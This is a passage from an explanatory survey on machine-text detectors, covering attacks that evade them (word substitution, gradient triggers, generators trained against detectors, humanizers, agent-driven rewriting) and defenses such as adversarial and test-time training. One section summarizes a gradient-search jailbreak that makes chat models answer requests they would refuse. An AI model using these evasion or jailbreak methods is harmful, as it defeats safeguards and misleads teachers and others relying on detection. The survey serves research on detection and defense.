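| "grand" kept, "touching" replaced by "poignant" | 0.41 |

TextFooler starts with "superb" because it has the highest importance, 0.29. Neither replacement changes the label, so it keeps "grand", which lowers the confidence more. It then replaces "touching", which has an importance of 0.13, with "poignant", and the score falls below 0.5. The classifier now labels the review negative, although "the acting is grand and the ending is poignant" is still praise.

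Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, on IMDB film reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, though TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length. The attack needed an average of 1,134 queries per review. Its success depended mostly on the information in BERT's scores. On a set of one-sentence reviews, accuracy fell to 11.5% when TextFooler used the scores to rank words by importance, but only to 68.3% when it replaced the same share of words chosen at random.

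The other targets were classifiers for news topics, fake news, restaurant and business reviews, and the relation between two sentences, and none was a detector of machine-written text. In the film review task, the altered texts also transferred poorly between models. An older type of network still correctly classified 85.1% of the reviews made to fool BERT, compared with 89.8% of ordinary reviews, so an attacker without access to that network would have gained little.

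Word substitution works on detectors, though less dramatically. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), replacing words with synonyms from a lexical database succeeded 51% of the time against Fast-DetectGPT, 37% against Binoculars and 43% against a detector fine-tuned from GPT-2. The paper's own attack raised these figures to 61%, 66% and 74%. According to *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), synonym substitution remains effective against widely used detectors, whereas simple text cleaning reverses character edits.

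### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

Jin and colleagues asked people whether the altered one-sentence reviews were similar to the originals, and the answers averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 that the researchers thought a fair attack should reach.

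Some substitutions were bad. TextFooler turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and "great character interaction" into "gargantuan character interaction". A grammar checker found that half of the altered texts had more errors than their originals. Human judges correctly distinguished altered one-sentence reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then made the attack stricter by raising the minimum similarity scores until people agreed that the meaning survived, and by rejecting any change that introduced a grammatical error. The attack's success rate against BERT on the IMDB reviews dropped from 85.0% to 13.9%, and on four other datasets it ended between 5.3% and 14.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from the similarity requirements. Removing the requirement that each replacement be a close synonym brought success on IMDB back up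 to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

This criticism is stronger for film reviews than for detectors. Changing "riveting" to "baffling" may change a review's correct label, so the classifier may not have made a mistake, but a machine-written essay is still machine-written after the same change. A student trying to evade a detector needs an essay that will get a decent grade, so they can change the meaning a lot but have less room for bad grammar. A spammer may accept both changed meaning and bad grammar. The 13.9% therefore probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve against a similarly robust detector, and the 85.0% is too high for any attacker who cares how the text reads.

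### Following the gradient

With white-box access, an attacker can use the detector's gradients instead of trying words one at a time. This is easy with images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but text changes by whole tokens, so the attacker needs a way to estimate the effect of replacing one.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used an approximation for this. Let *e* be the embedding of the present token (the list of numbers that represents it in the network), *e*′ that of a possible replacement, and *L* a penalty that is low when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Then

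change in *L* ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*L*

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the penalty at the present token. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate is unreliable for large jumps, so the search tests the most promising candidates on the classifier, keeps the best and repeats.

The team used this method to find triggers, which are short sequences that change the answer when placed in front of any text. In one test they excluded words that express an opinion and searched for three words that would make positive film reviews look negative. The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut accuracy to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. The attacker needs the gradients only during the search, and afterwards anyone can paste the trigger in front of a review.

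Some triggers also transferred to models not used in the search. Wallace and colleagues attacked models trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which crowd workers had often written "nobody" into sentences that had to be false. Their search, which used two models, found that putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made the models classify true sentences as false. It also cut the accuracy of a third model, not used in the search, from 90.88% to 0.50% on such pairs. This trigger reflects an accident of the training data, though "zoning tapping fiennes" has no such obvious explanation. The result therefore also supports the accident view, and balanced data would probably weaken the "nobody" trigger.

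A prefix can also shift a score the other way, making a human author's text look machine-written. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took the human-written news passage that a detector rated most machine-like and put it in front of other human passages. This lowered the AUROC of every neural and probability-based detector they tried. The attack required no gradients, and a malicious co-author could do something similar to a shared document.

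Gradient attacks on detectors themselves came later, and Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe *GradEscape* as the first. They used the detector's gradients to train a model that rewrites machine text. During training, the detector received weighted mixtures of token embeddings, which can change gradually, instead of single tokens. If attackers can only query a detector, they first build a copy of it. Meng and colleagues trace the main weakness to differences in style within the detectors' training data. It is unclear whether cleaner data would help, because these differences could come from how the data was collected or from how the generators write.

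### Odd strings and the perplexity filter

The best-known result of gradient-guided search is an attack on chat models by Zou and colleagues (2023), described in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). The attack combined gradients with random search to find strings that make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. One string could work for many requests, and the attack also transferred from open models to commercial ones such as ChatGPT, whose weights the attackers could not see.

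These targets were models that write text, so the experiment did not measure how easily a detector's score can be moved. It does give a detector's builder reason to doubt that text is too discrete for optimization or that secret weights are sufficient protection.

The strings themselves looked like gibberish, which suggested a defense. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

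log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens)

Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejects any request whose perplexity is above a threshold, which they set so that a collection of harmful but normally worded requests would pass. The filter caught at least 99% of the requests with an attack string. The team also changed the search to look for strings that were both effective and low in perplexity. As they gave more weight to low perplexity, the attack soon worked no better than a harmful request with no string. However, a version of the filter that checked short stretches of text also rejected about one in ten ordinary requests. These results apply to the search methods of 2023, and the team thought better ones might overcome the filter.

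Attacking a detector is harder than attacking a chat model in one respect, because a teacher who reads an essay will notice gibberish, while usually nobody reads a request before it reaches a chat model. But a filter for surprising text fits awkwardly with machine-text detection, since probability-based detectors treat surprising text as human. A school could flag essays that are too surprising as well as those that are too predictable, but it would then flag some eccentric human writers. The filter also doesn't catch attacks that produce fluent prose.

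### Training a generator against a detector

An attacker can also change the generator, so that its first draft already gets a low score. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, had Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write two continuations of the same opening. A detector scored both, and the researchers trained the model to favor the one that looked more human to the detector. In simplified form, the training maximizes

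reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The reward is based on the detector's output, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behavior. Without this constraint, a model trained only to improve its score can lose its ability to write. In one run with a small β, the AUROC of the commercial detector GPTZero fell to 0.06, but the model wrote nonsense, such as a scientific abstract that began with neuroimaging evidence and went straight on to British Army battalions at Singapore.

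The attack worked on several detectors even with little loss of quality. The table gives AUROCs on short continuations of web texts. Each column after the first is for a model trained against one detector, and the rows show how well all five detectors did against that model.

| Detector tested | No training | Against OpenAI's RoBERTa | Against Originality | Against Winston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
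| OpenAI's larger RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Winston | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The clearest case of an attack transferring to another detector is Originality, a commercial product. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.69 on text from a model trained only against OpenAI's public detector. Originality also uses a network similar to RoBERTa, which probably explains much of the drop. Sapling's score hardly changed, and GPTZero's rose slightly. Nicks and colleagues report an average fall of 0.15 for commercial detectors after training against OpenAI's, but the four figures in the table average only half that, mostly because of Originality's drop. GPTZero and Winston were close to guessing even before the attack, so their results provide little evidence about evasion.

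Transfer was also limited among open detectors. Training against OpenAI's detector left DetectGPT, which measures how a text's probability changes after slight rewording, with an AUROC of 0.81. Training against a detector that used only the text's probability cut that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32 but raised that of OpenAI's detector slightly, to 0.86. The attack can therefore reverse one detector's scores while leaving intact the differences that other detectors measure.

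Detection did worse in a test closer to school use. The researchers trained a small chat model against Originality for about two hours and had it write stories from creative-writing prompts. Originality's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 89% to 32%, although its AUROC was still 0.85. A second round of training lowered the TPR to 23%. They estimated that collecting the data and training the model cost a few hundred dollars.

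The attack's effect on writing quality depended on how far it lowered the detector's AUROC. GPT-4 chose the trained model's writing over the original model's 52.1% of the time when the AUROC of OpenAI's detector was 0.62, but only 41.1% when it was 0.28. In one case where GPT-4 had found a gain in quality, human judges seemed to find a slight loss.

Nicks and colleagues conclude that people should stop relying on such detectors, and that robust detection may be impossible in practice because an attacker can repeat the training against any new detector. However, they tested only fixed detectors and did not retrain any on the evasive model's output. Their argument also assumes that the attacker can query the new detector, or one like it, often enough, which is realistic for a detector sold to the public but less so for one that a single institution keeps private.

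Researchers have continued to use detector scores as rewards. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several such studies and makes preserving meaning a strict requirement instead of one part of the reward. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), a contest entry, describes a model trained against a stand-in detector from an earlier round. The model achieved high evasion rates by simplifying its language, without developing a more elaborate human style. So a low detector score can be weak evidence that a text resembles human writing.

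### Training a generator toward human writing

Attackers may not even need a detector. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained models, without using any detector scores, to prefer a human-written text over a machine-written one with the same title. They used BBC news articles and scientific abstracts, with roughly 6,000 to 7,000 pairs for each model and kind of text.

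In one version, they chose the pairs at random. In the other, they chose pairs that differed greatly on the ten style features that best helped a simple classifier separate the two classes. The table shows the macro-F1 of five detectors on news, half written by humans and half by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Giving every text the same label would again score 0.33.

| Detector | Original model | After random pairs | After selected pairs |
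|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| RADAR | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Binoculars | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on this news collection | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

At 1% FPR, RADAR's TPR dropped from 93.2% to 62.0% with random pairs and to 32.4% with selected ones. It still did far better than LLM-DetectAIve, another neural detector, whose TPR fell from 31.2% to 0.1% with random pairs and to 1.7% with selected ones. MAGE, also neural, had a TPR of only 5.4% at 1% FPR before the attack. At 5% FPR its TPR was 99.7%, which random pairs reduced to 5.7%.

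The attack had less effect in other settings. On news from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the fine-tuned RoBERTa fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. It also stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 on Llama's scientific abstracts, even after a second round of training. Training a detector on the right kind of text can therefore protect it from this attack, but the collapse on Llama's news shows that it doesn't always.

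Measurements by Pedrotti and colleagues only partly support their explanation that the detectors failed because the texts had become more human in style. In a statistical test, the stylistic separation between human and machine texts was 0.763 before training, 0.764 after training on random pairs, and 0.714 after training on selected pairs. Of 18 features listed for Llama, 13 moved further from human writing after training on random pairs, including word length and the share of adjectives. The new texts had moved outside the range that the detectors classified as machine-written without coming much closer to human texts. A detector trained on the new texts might well separate them from human texts again.

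People found all the versions hard to identify. When asked to pick the machine text from a pair, most raters were right between 40% and 60% of the time, and they agreed little with each other. After the training, Llama's articles became somewhat easier to spot and Gemma's became harder. The team did not ask the raters about fluency, but took these results as indirect evidence that the texts were still fluent.

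### A ceiling for every detector

The mathematical argument does not depend on how a detector works. Imagine a list of every possible text, with the probability that a human writer would produce each one and the probability that a machine would. The total variation distance between the two, TV, is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |*P*_human(*x*) − *P*_machine(*x*)|

The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. As Schnell explains, even a detector that knew both sets of probabilities would have an average error rate of ½(1 − TV) when both sources are equally common.

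Suppose, for example, that a question has only four possible answers. People give answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a machine gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so TV, which is half their sum, is 0.4. The best possible rule attributes A and B to people and C and D to the machine, and it is wrong 30% of the time for either source.

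Sadasivan and colleagues turned this limit into a bound on AUROC. At any threshold, a detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, because TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. The true-positive rate also cannot exceed 1. The best conceivable curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it gives the bound:

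AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.51 |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 0.90 |

A practical detector, one that catches 90% of machine texts at 1% FPR, is possible only if the TV between human and machine text is at least 0.89. TV bounds on detector performance are upper limits that even the best detector may not reach. In the four-answer example, the AUROC bound is 0.82, but the best possible ranking of the answers gives only 0.75.

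The bound also gives a minimum TV for a given AUROC. Gehring and Paaßen measured an AUROC of 0.998 on untouched student essays and fully machine-written ones. That would require a TV of about 0.94 or more, so the two collections must have been very different. However, TV includes every difference between them, whether it is a stray line break or a machine's style.

The bound supports a pessimistic forecast only if TV also shrinks as models improve or as attackers adjust their output. Paraphrasing might reduce it. Sadasivan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that larger models lower TV. In the first, they trained small networks on artificial sequences only three tokens long, and the larger of these networks came closer to the source. In the second, TV between web text and GPT-2's output fell as GPT-2 grew, but they could estimate it only after sorting the whole vocabulary into five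 groups, which hides most of the differences a detector could use.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about current chatbots. The networks in both were trained to reproduce a body of text, whereas companies train chatbots to be helpful, which can give them a recognizable style. A more capable chatbot's writing might differ more from ordinary student prose than GPT-2's did. But the chatbot can also imitate a given writer better when asked, so TV probably depends on how people use the model as well as on its size.

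Human writing also has no single distribution to measure against. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language are different sources, and that a model's output changes with its version and instructions. A general-purpose detector must distinguish even the human and machine sources that are most alike. A high TV between one school's essays and one chatbot's default style doesn't imply a high TV between other pairs of sources.

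### More text for each decision

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reject the conclusion that detection is hopeless when TV is small. TV depends on how much text the detector sees, because slight differences add up. Someone judging a social media account, for example, can read hundreds of posts.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, sentences are independent, and nothing else separates the two sources. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) between the sources is 0.1. The best detector counts the sentences that contain the phrase and labels the text machine-written if they are the majority.

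| Sentences | TV | Average error of the best detector | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% | 0.595 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 31% | 0.81 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 16% | 0.95 |
| 401 | 0.96 | 2% | 0.999 |

In general, for *n* independent samples from the same source, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV for *n* samples ≈ 1 − e^(−*nC*)

The constant *C*, called the Chernoff information, is larger when the two sources are easier to tell apart, and is zero only if they are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that a detector needs a number of samples proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the TV for one sample, so halving δ quadruples the number of samples needed. They extend the result to samples that are not independent, such as sentences in an essay, which share a topic and an author. The detector needs still more text in these cases.

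Their experiments show the same general trend. The AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors and a commercial detector rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts became longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. This gain is surprisingly large, because two independent texts would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves. Part of the improvement may come from how the team built the pairs.

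The two theoretical results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens to detection as human and machine text become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence can make up for that. Which result matters more depends on the use. A platform looking for automated accounts can wait for more posts. A teacher has one essay of fixed length, and adding the student's earlier essays helps only if they came from the same source, which they didn't if the student used a chatbot only once.

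More text also helps only if the detector still tends to score machine-written text higher than human text. The best detector in the theory uses the exact probability that the attacked generator produces each text, but a real detector has only what it learned from its training data. Nicks and colleagues trained a chat model to write essays of about 250 tokens, and the AUROC of OpenAI's detector on them fell from 0.83 to 0.26. The detector now usually scored human essays higher than the model's, and averaging the scores over several such essays would probably make this mistake more consistent. To benefit from the extra text, the detector's builder would first have to collect essays from the altered model and train the detector on them.

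## The view that broader and adversarial training makes detectors robust enough

Many builders of detectors accept that attackers have beaten most of the detectors described so far, and they blame narrow training. Those detectors were mostly small networks trained on a few kinds of human writing, a few generators and no disguised text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, make this argument for Pangram, the commercial detector their company sells. They agree that neural detectors usually do poorly on text unlike their training data. They propose training on a collection comparable in size to those used for language models.

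The builders also demand less of a detector than the pessimists do. They consider it useful if it catches most machine text and rarely flags human writing, even if some attacks succeed. Emi and Spero measured a false positive rate of 9.24% for a competitor, Originality, and called it too high to be practical because most checked documents are human-written. By this standard, an attack that needs expertise or spoils the prose does limited damage, because few people will use it.

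### Hard-negative mining

Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, but found that adding random examples stopped improving accuracy after a certain point. They suspect that most texts are too easy. Under the usual training loss, a human text that the detector gives a 0.01 probability of being machine-written has a loss of −log(0.99), or about 0.01, and hardly changes the network's weights. A human text given a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 3.0, as much as 300 of the easy ones.

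Hard-negative mining finds human texts that the classifier mistakes for machine-written ones. The team first trains a classifier on human texts and their "mirrors", which are machine-written texts on the same topic and of about the same length. For an essay, for example, a language model suggests a title and then writes a new essay under it. The team then runs the classifier over the large pool of human documents. They add each document it flags to the training set with the label "human", add a new mirror of it with the label "machine", and train again.

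The mirrors keep the correction from creating a new shortcut. If the classifier wrongly flags short, cheerful hotel reviews, adding only those reviews would teach it that short, cheerful reviews are human. With the mirrors, both classes contain such reviews, and the network has to learn some other difference. Gururangan and colleagues recommended the same balancing for sentence pairs. However, it balances only the features that the mirrors copy. A line break left over from how the human texts were collected would still separate the classes, so it has to be removed by cleaning. Emi and Spero standardized spaces and quotation marks in their benchmark so that no detector could rely on formatting.

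On that benchmark of 1,976 documents, covering ten kinds of writing and eight language models, Pangram was 99% accurate. It caught more than 97% of each model's texts at a 1% false positive rate. The company chose the test, so the detector's results on unfamiliar material are more informative. The team removed all email from the training data and scored public emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Pangram flagged 0.8% of the human emails and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones. It also flagged none of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, which the team had kept out of training.

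The email result counts against the strongest version of the accident view, because a detector that had learned only the quirks of its training collection should have failed on a new kind of writing. But nobody had tried to disguise any of these machine texts.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training adds the disguise. RADAR, which Hu, Chen and Ho introduced in 2023, pairs the detector with a paraphraser, a language model that rewords machine text. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, describe the two as training jointly: the paraphraser tries to evade the detector, and the detector tries to classify both the originals and the paraphrases correctly. Let *p* be the detector's estimate that a text is machine-written, *h* a human text, *m* a machine text and *G*(*m*) its paraphrase. In simplified form, the game is

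paraphraser: maximize the average of 1 − *p*(*G*(*m*))

detector: minimize the average of −log(1 − *p*(*h*)) − log *p*(*m*) − log *p*(*G*(*m*))

Suppose the paraphraser produces two versions of a text, and the detector scores them 0.9 and 0.4. The paraphraser's rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so it shifts toward wording like the second version's. The detector's penalties are 0.11 and 0.92, so it also learns mostly from the second version. As the paraphraser finds new wordings that lower the detector's score, the detector trains on them.

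*Iron Sharpens Iron* introduces GREATER, in which the opponent changes individual words instead of rewriting whole passages. Like TextFooler, the opponent replaces the most important words one at a time until the detector's classification changes, but it ranks the words with a substitute network instead of by deleting them. It then undoes any replacements the attack doesn't need. The detector trains on the original and altered text together, both labelled "machine". In the same training step, the opponent updates its estimate of which words matter. The attacks grow stronger during training, so the detector progresses from easy examples to hard ones.

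The paper measures attack success as the share of machine texts that a detector catches before an attack but misses afterwards. Averaged over 16 kinds of attack, success fell from 45.20% against an ordinary fine-tuned detector to 5.53% against one trained with GREATER.

| Attack | Ordinary detector | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed small edits | 35% | 19% | 9% |
| Paraphrasing | 71% | 2% | 3% |
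| Typos introduced during generation | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| TextFooler's word substitution | 72% | 14% | 6% |
| GREATER's own opponent | 97% | 71% | 46% |

Both methods also protected against attacks they weren't trained on. RADAR trained only against paraphrases, yet TextFooler's success rate fell to a fifth of its former level. GREATER, trained only against word substitution, resisted paraphrasing almost as well as RADAR did. But the strongest attack in the study, shown in the last row, still succeeded against GREATER almost half the time, although it needed an average of 191 queries instead of 63.

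The study also gives some support to the claim that small networks are part of the problem. After the same training, paraphrasing still succeeded 36% and 43% of the time against two versions of ALBERT, a compact network with 12 to 18 million parameters. It succeeded less than 2% of the time against the largest network, which has 561 million. But the larger version of another network, DeBERTa, did worse than the smaller one.

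Attack success rates don't measure how often a detector flags human writing. A detector that flagged every text would have an attack success rate of zero. Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, found a similar problem when they ran RADAR on student essays, many of them by learners of English. At its default threshold, RADAR flagged 79% of disguised machine essays but also 52% of human ones. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 3% of ordinary machine essays. All three worked for Pangram, a competitor. Still, RADAR did far better on BBC news in Pedrotti and colleagues' tests, which suggests that adversarial training does not replace varied human text.

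### Adversarial training with few examples

A school or a small publisher may have only a few dozen texts of known authorship. Duan and colleagues designed their method, REACT, for collections of 32 to 256 labeled texts. They report that earlier adversarially trained detectors, given 64 examples from the RAID benchmark, performed close to chance when a language model rewrote machine text to sound human.

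REACT's attacker keeps a pool of texts and a substitute detector that ranks them. For each training text, it picks the most human-looking and the most machine-looking text in the pool and has a language model rewrite the training text to resemble the first and not the second. The real detector classifies the rewrite, and the substitute learns to predict that classification. The real detector then trains on both the original and the rewrite, and the rewrite joins the pool, where later attacks may use it as an example. Rewrites get half the weight of originals in training, because otherwise the growing number of machine-labeled texts could overwhelm the few human ones.

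A second penalty trains the network to form similar internal summaries of the original and the rewrite if they have the same label, and different ones if their labels differ. With so little data, this comparison gives the network more to learn from than the labels alone.

Attacks on REACT succeeded 10.04% of the time on average across four datasets, four attack methods and four training set sizes. The rate ranged from 0.44% on the easiest dataset to 22.89% on RAID. Without an attack, REACT's average accuracy was 93.6% on test sets with equal numbers of human and machine texts. The resulting 6.4% error rate is high for a system whose results might be used to accuse someone.

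The quality of the attacker used in training made a large difference. On RAID, with 256 training texts, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against a detector trained with the full method and 29% of the time against one with no adversarial training. When the team replaced the chosen examples with a plain instruction to write like a human, the success rate rose to 62%. Training against a weak attacker can therefore leave a detector more vulnerable than it was before.

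REACT also did well on one unfamiliar collection, the questions and answers in HC3. After training on a few student essays, it was 86.6% accurate on HC3, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary RoBERTa detector and 51.6% for GREATER, which was trained on the same essays.

### Training on the output of humanizers

Students who want to disguise an essay are more likely to pay for a humanizer, a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to get it past detectors, than to build an attack. Masrour and colleagues sorted 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools by quality. The worst inserted invented citations, strings of question marks and nonsensical sentences. In comparisons of each original with its rewritten version, GPT-4o chose the rewritten one 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% for the worst. Humanizers therefore usually make the text worse, though a good one may not make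 it much worse.

The team then trained two detectors using a network with about 12 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the smaller RoBERTa. They trained one without any humanized text. For the other, they included humanized text from the better tools, less than 1% of the collection, and repeated it 18 times to give it more weight.

| Detector | Ordinary machine text caught at 5% FPR | Humanized text caught at 5% FPR | Humanized text caught, default threshold | FPR, default threshold |
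|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| New detector, no humanized training text | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| New detector, with humanized training text | 100% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

The third row may be the best evidence for the builders' view. A large network with broad training detected 95.7% of humanized text at a 5% false positive rate, though it had not been trained on any. Adding humanized text to the training data raised this by less than three percentage points.

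At the default threshold the gain looks much larger, from 73.1% to 97.5%, but the FPR rose more than tenfold. Given 900 student essays and 100 humanized machine essays, the first version would catch 73 of the machine essays and wrongly flag about 2 students. The second would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 31, so almost a quarter of its flags would be false. Most universities should probably prefer the first version. Training on all the tools, including the bad ones, raised the FPR further, to 6.0%, perhaps because clumsy humanized prose resembles the writing of weaker students.

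Masrour and colleagues also trained Pangram's detector on human essays that had gone through a humanizer, labeling them human so that the network would learn to ignore the humanizer's changes. When they left these essays out, detection of humanized text at 5% FPR fell from 98.3% to 96.8%. Duan and colleagues did the opposite in REACT and labeled rewritten human texts as machine-written. The choice matters to a student who writes an essay and then runs it through a rewording tool, because REACT's training teaches a detector to flag that essay.

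Finally, the team built a humanizer to evade its own detector by training GPT-4o on humanized text that the detector had missed. At its default threshold, the detector still flagged 93.2% of the humanizer's output, which was only of middling quality. This was a mild test because the humanizer was trained once on a fixed set of successful evasions, whereas a determined attacker would keep checking new attempts against the detector.

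### Adapting to incoming text

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) gave an AI coding agent access to a detector and had it revise the instructions for a rewriting model until the rewritten scientific abstracts passed as human. The detector Pangram caught 96% of ordinary machine-written abstracts but only 27% of the rewritten ones.

The team sees this as a problem of timing. Once a company releases a detector, it stays fixed until its next update, and evaders can adjust their text to it. The team proposes test-time adaptation, which lets the detector adjust after the evaders do, using the texts people submit. Nobody knows whether a person or a machine wrote those texts, so the detector has to learn from them without labels.

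It can do so if it also has a collection of texts that are certainly human. The training rule is

minimize the share of submitted texts classified as human, while still classifying every known human text as human

Suppose 1,000 essays come in, 600 by students and 400 by a disguised model. A classifier that passes every essay satisfies the condition but counts all 1,000 as human. It can lower that count to 600 by rejecting the disguised essays, which share habits that the known human essays lack. It cannot go lower without breaking the condition, because the students' essays resemble the known human ones. The best classifier under this rule therefore separates the two groups without any labels on the submissions. In practice, the method alternates between estimating the human share of the submissions and training the classifier on that estimate.

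The adapted detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text. Ren and colleagues then ran three rounds between the agent and the detectors. An ordinary detector, retrained each round on all earlier disguises, caught only 49% of the machine text in the last round, while the adapting one caught 99%. The agent needed more attempts to beat the ordinary detector in later rounds, but it still succeeded.

Pangram's 27% and the adapted detector's 93.3% are not quite comparable. Pangram classified whole abstracts, while the adapted detector classified single sentences, which should have favored Pangram. But Pangram's published accuracy implies that it flagged almost no human abstracts in this test, whereas the adapted detector's accuracy in the third round implies that it flagged about 10% of human sentences. With a stricter threshold, the adapted detector would have caught fewer disguised sentences, although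 a detector that combined all the sentences of an abstract might make up the difference.

Ren and colleagues found that a detector could separate human, ordinary machine and disguised text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, once it had seen samples of each. The mathematical limit that pessimists cite was therefore still far from constraining detection, at least for scientific abstracts from these models.

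Test-time adaptation requires submissions that include enough text with the same disguise, so it suits a company with many customers better than a teacher with one essay. In the main test, 75% of the unlabeled sentences were machine-written, although Ren and colleagues found that much smaller amounts also worked. The known human texts must also resemble the human texts that the detector will judge. When they came from scientific abstracts and the detector had to judge news, it flagged 86% of human news articles. The team also acknowledges that someone could submit misleading texts to spoil the training.

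### Attacks that nobody trained for

The main objection to the builders' view is that training covers only the attacks they have thought of. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, a detector trained on edited text cut the success rate of small edits from 35% to 5%, but paraphrasing still worked 55% of the time. Another detector, trained on paraphrases, cut the success rate of paraphrasing to 6%, but small edits still worked 32% of the time. GREATER's broader protection shows that training against a better opponent can narrow this gap, but the gap remains, since GREATER's own opponent still succeeds 46% of the time.

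Builders answer that they can update a detector when a new attack or model appears, as Pangram has done. In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues had it write 100 abstracts, and Pangram recognized AI involvement in 34% of them. In Pangram's own test that month, the rate was 99.5%. The difference may come from the length of the texts or how each team prompted the model. Pangram's results on GPT-5.4 improved greatly after it released a new version in May. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which used a May version to score whole books, also credits that version with better detection of humanized text and fewer false flags on non-native English.

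An update can come too late for texts people have already judged, and it gives evaders a new fixed target. Ren and colleagues found a disguise that also beat the May version. In an MIT News article by Adam Zewe, Ren says of this exchange between companies and humanizers that "the cycle can go on forever."

Even if detectors and humanizers keep updating in an endless cycle, the builders' standard of "good enough" is plausible for a student who buys a humanizer. The student has no control over when the humanizer's makers catch up with the latest detector, and may hand in an essay before they do. The standard is much less plausible for someone who can run an AI agent against the current detector, because that person does not have to wait. Agents of this kind are making such attacks easier.

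A detector's human training examples may be harder to keep current than its machine-written ones. A company can generate as much text as it likes from a new model, but text written since 2022 may contain undisclosed machine writing, so recent examples that are certainly human are hard to find. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of outdated human examples by training a detector on abstracts from 2010 and running it on later ones, all from before ChatGPT. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 14% for 2010 to 27% for 2020.

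A version that adapted to each year's text stayed at about 10%, but it caught less machine text. The only remedy the team knows for the shortage is to pay people to write and make sure they don't use a chatbot. Even then, what people write for pay may differ from what they write for a class.

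## The view that detectors should read what attacks leave unchanged

Adversarial training requires builders to keep collecting new attacks indefinitely, so some researchers would rather change what a detector measures. A detector should withstand an attack if it measures something the attack doesn't alter. TextFooler, for example, replaces words but hardly changes sentence length, and Nicks and colleagues found that a generator trained to fool one detector could leave another's performance almost intact.

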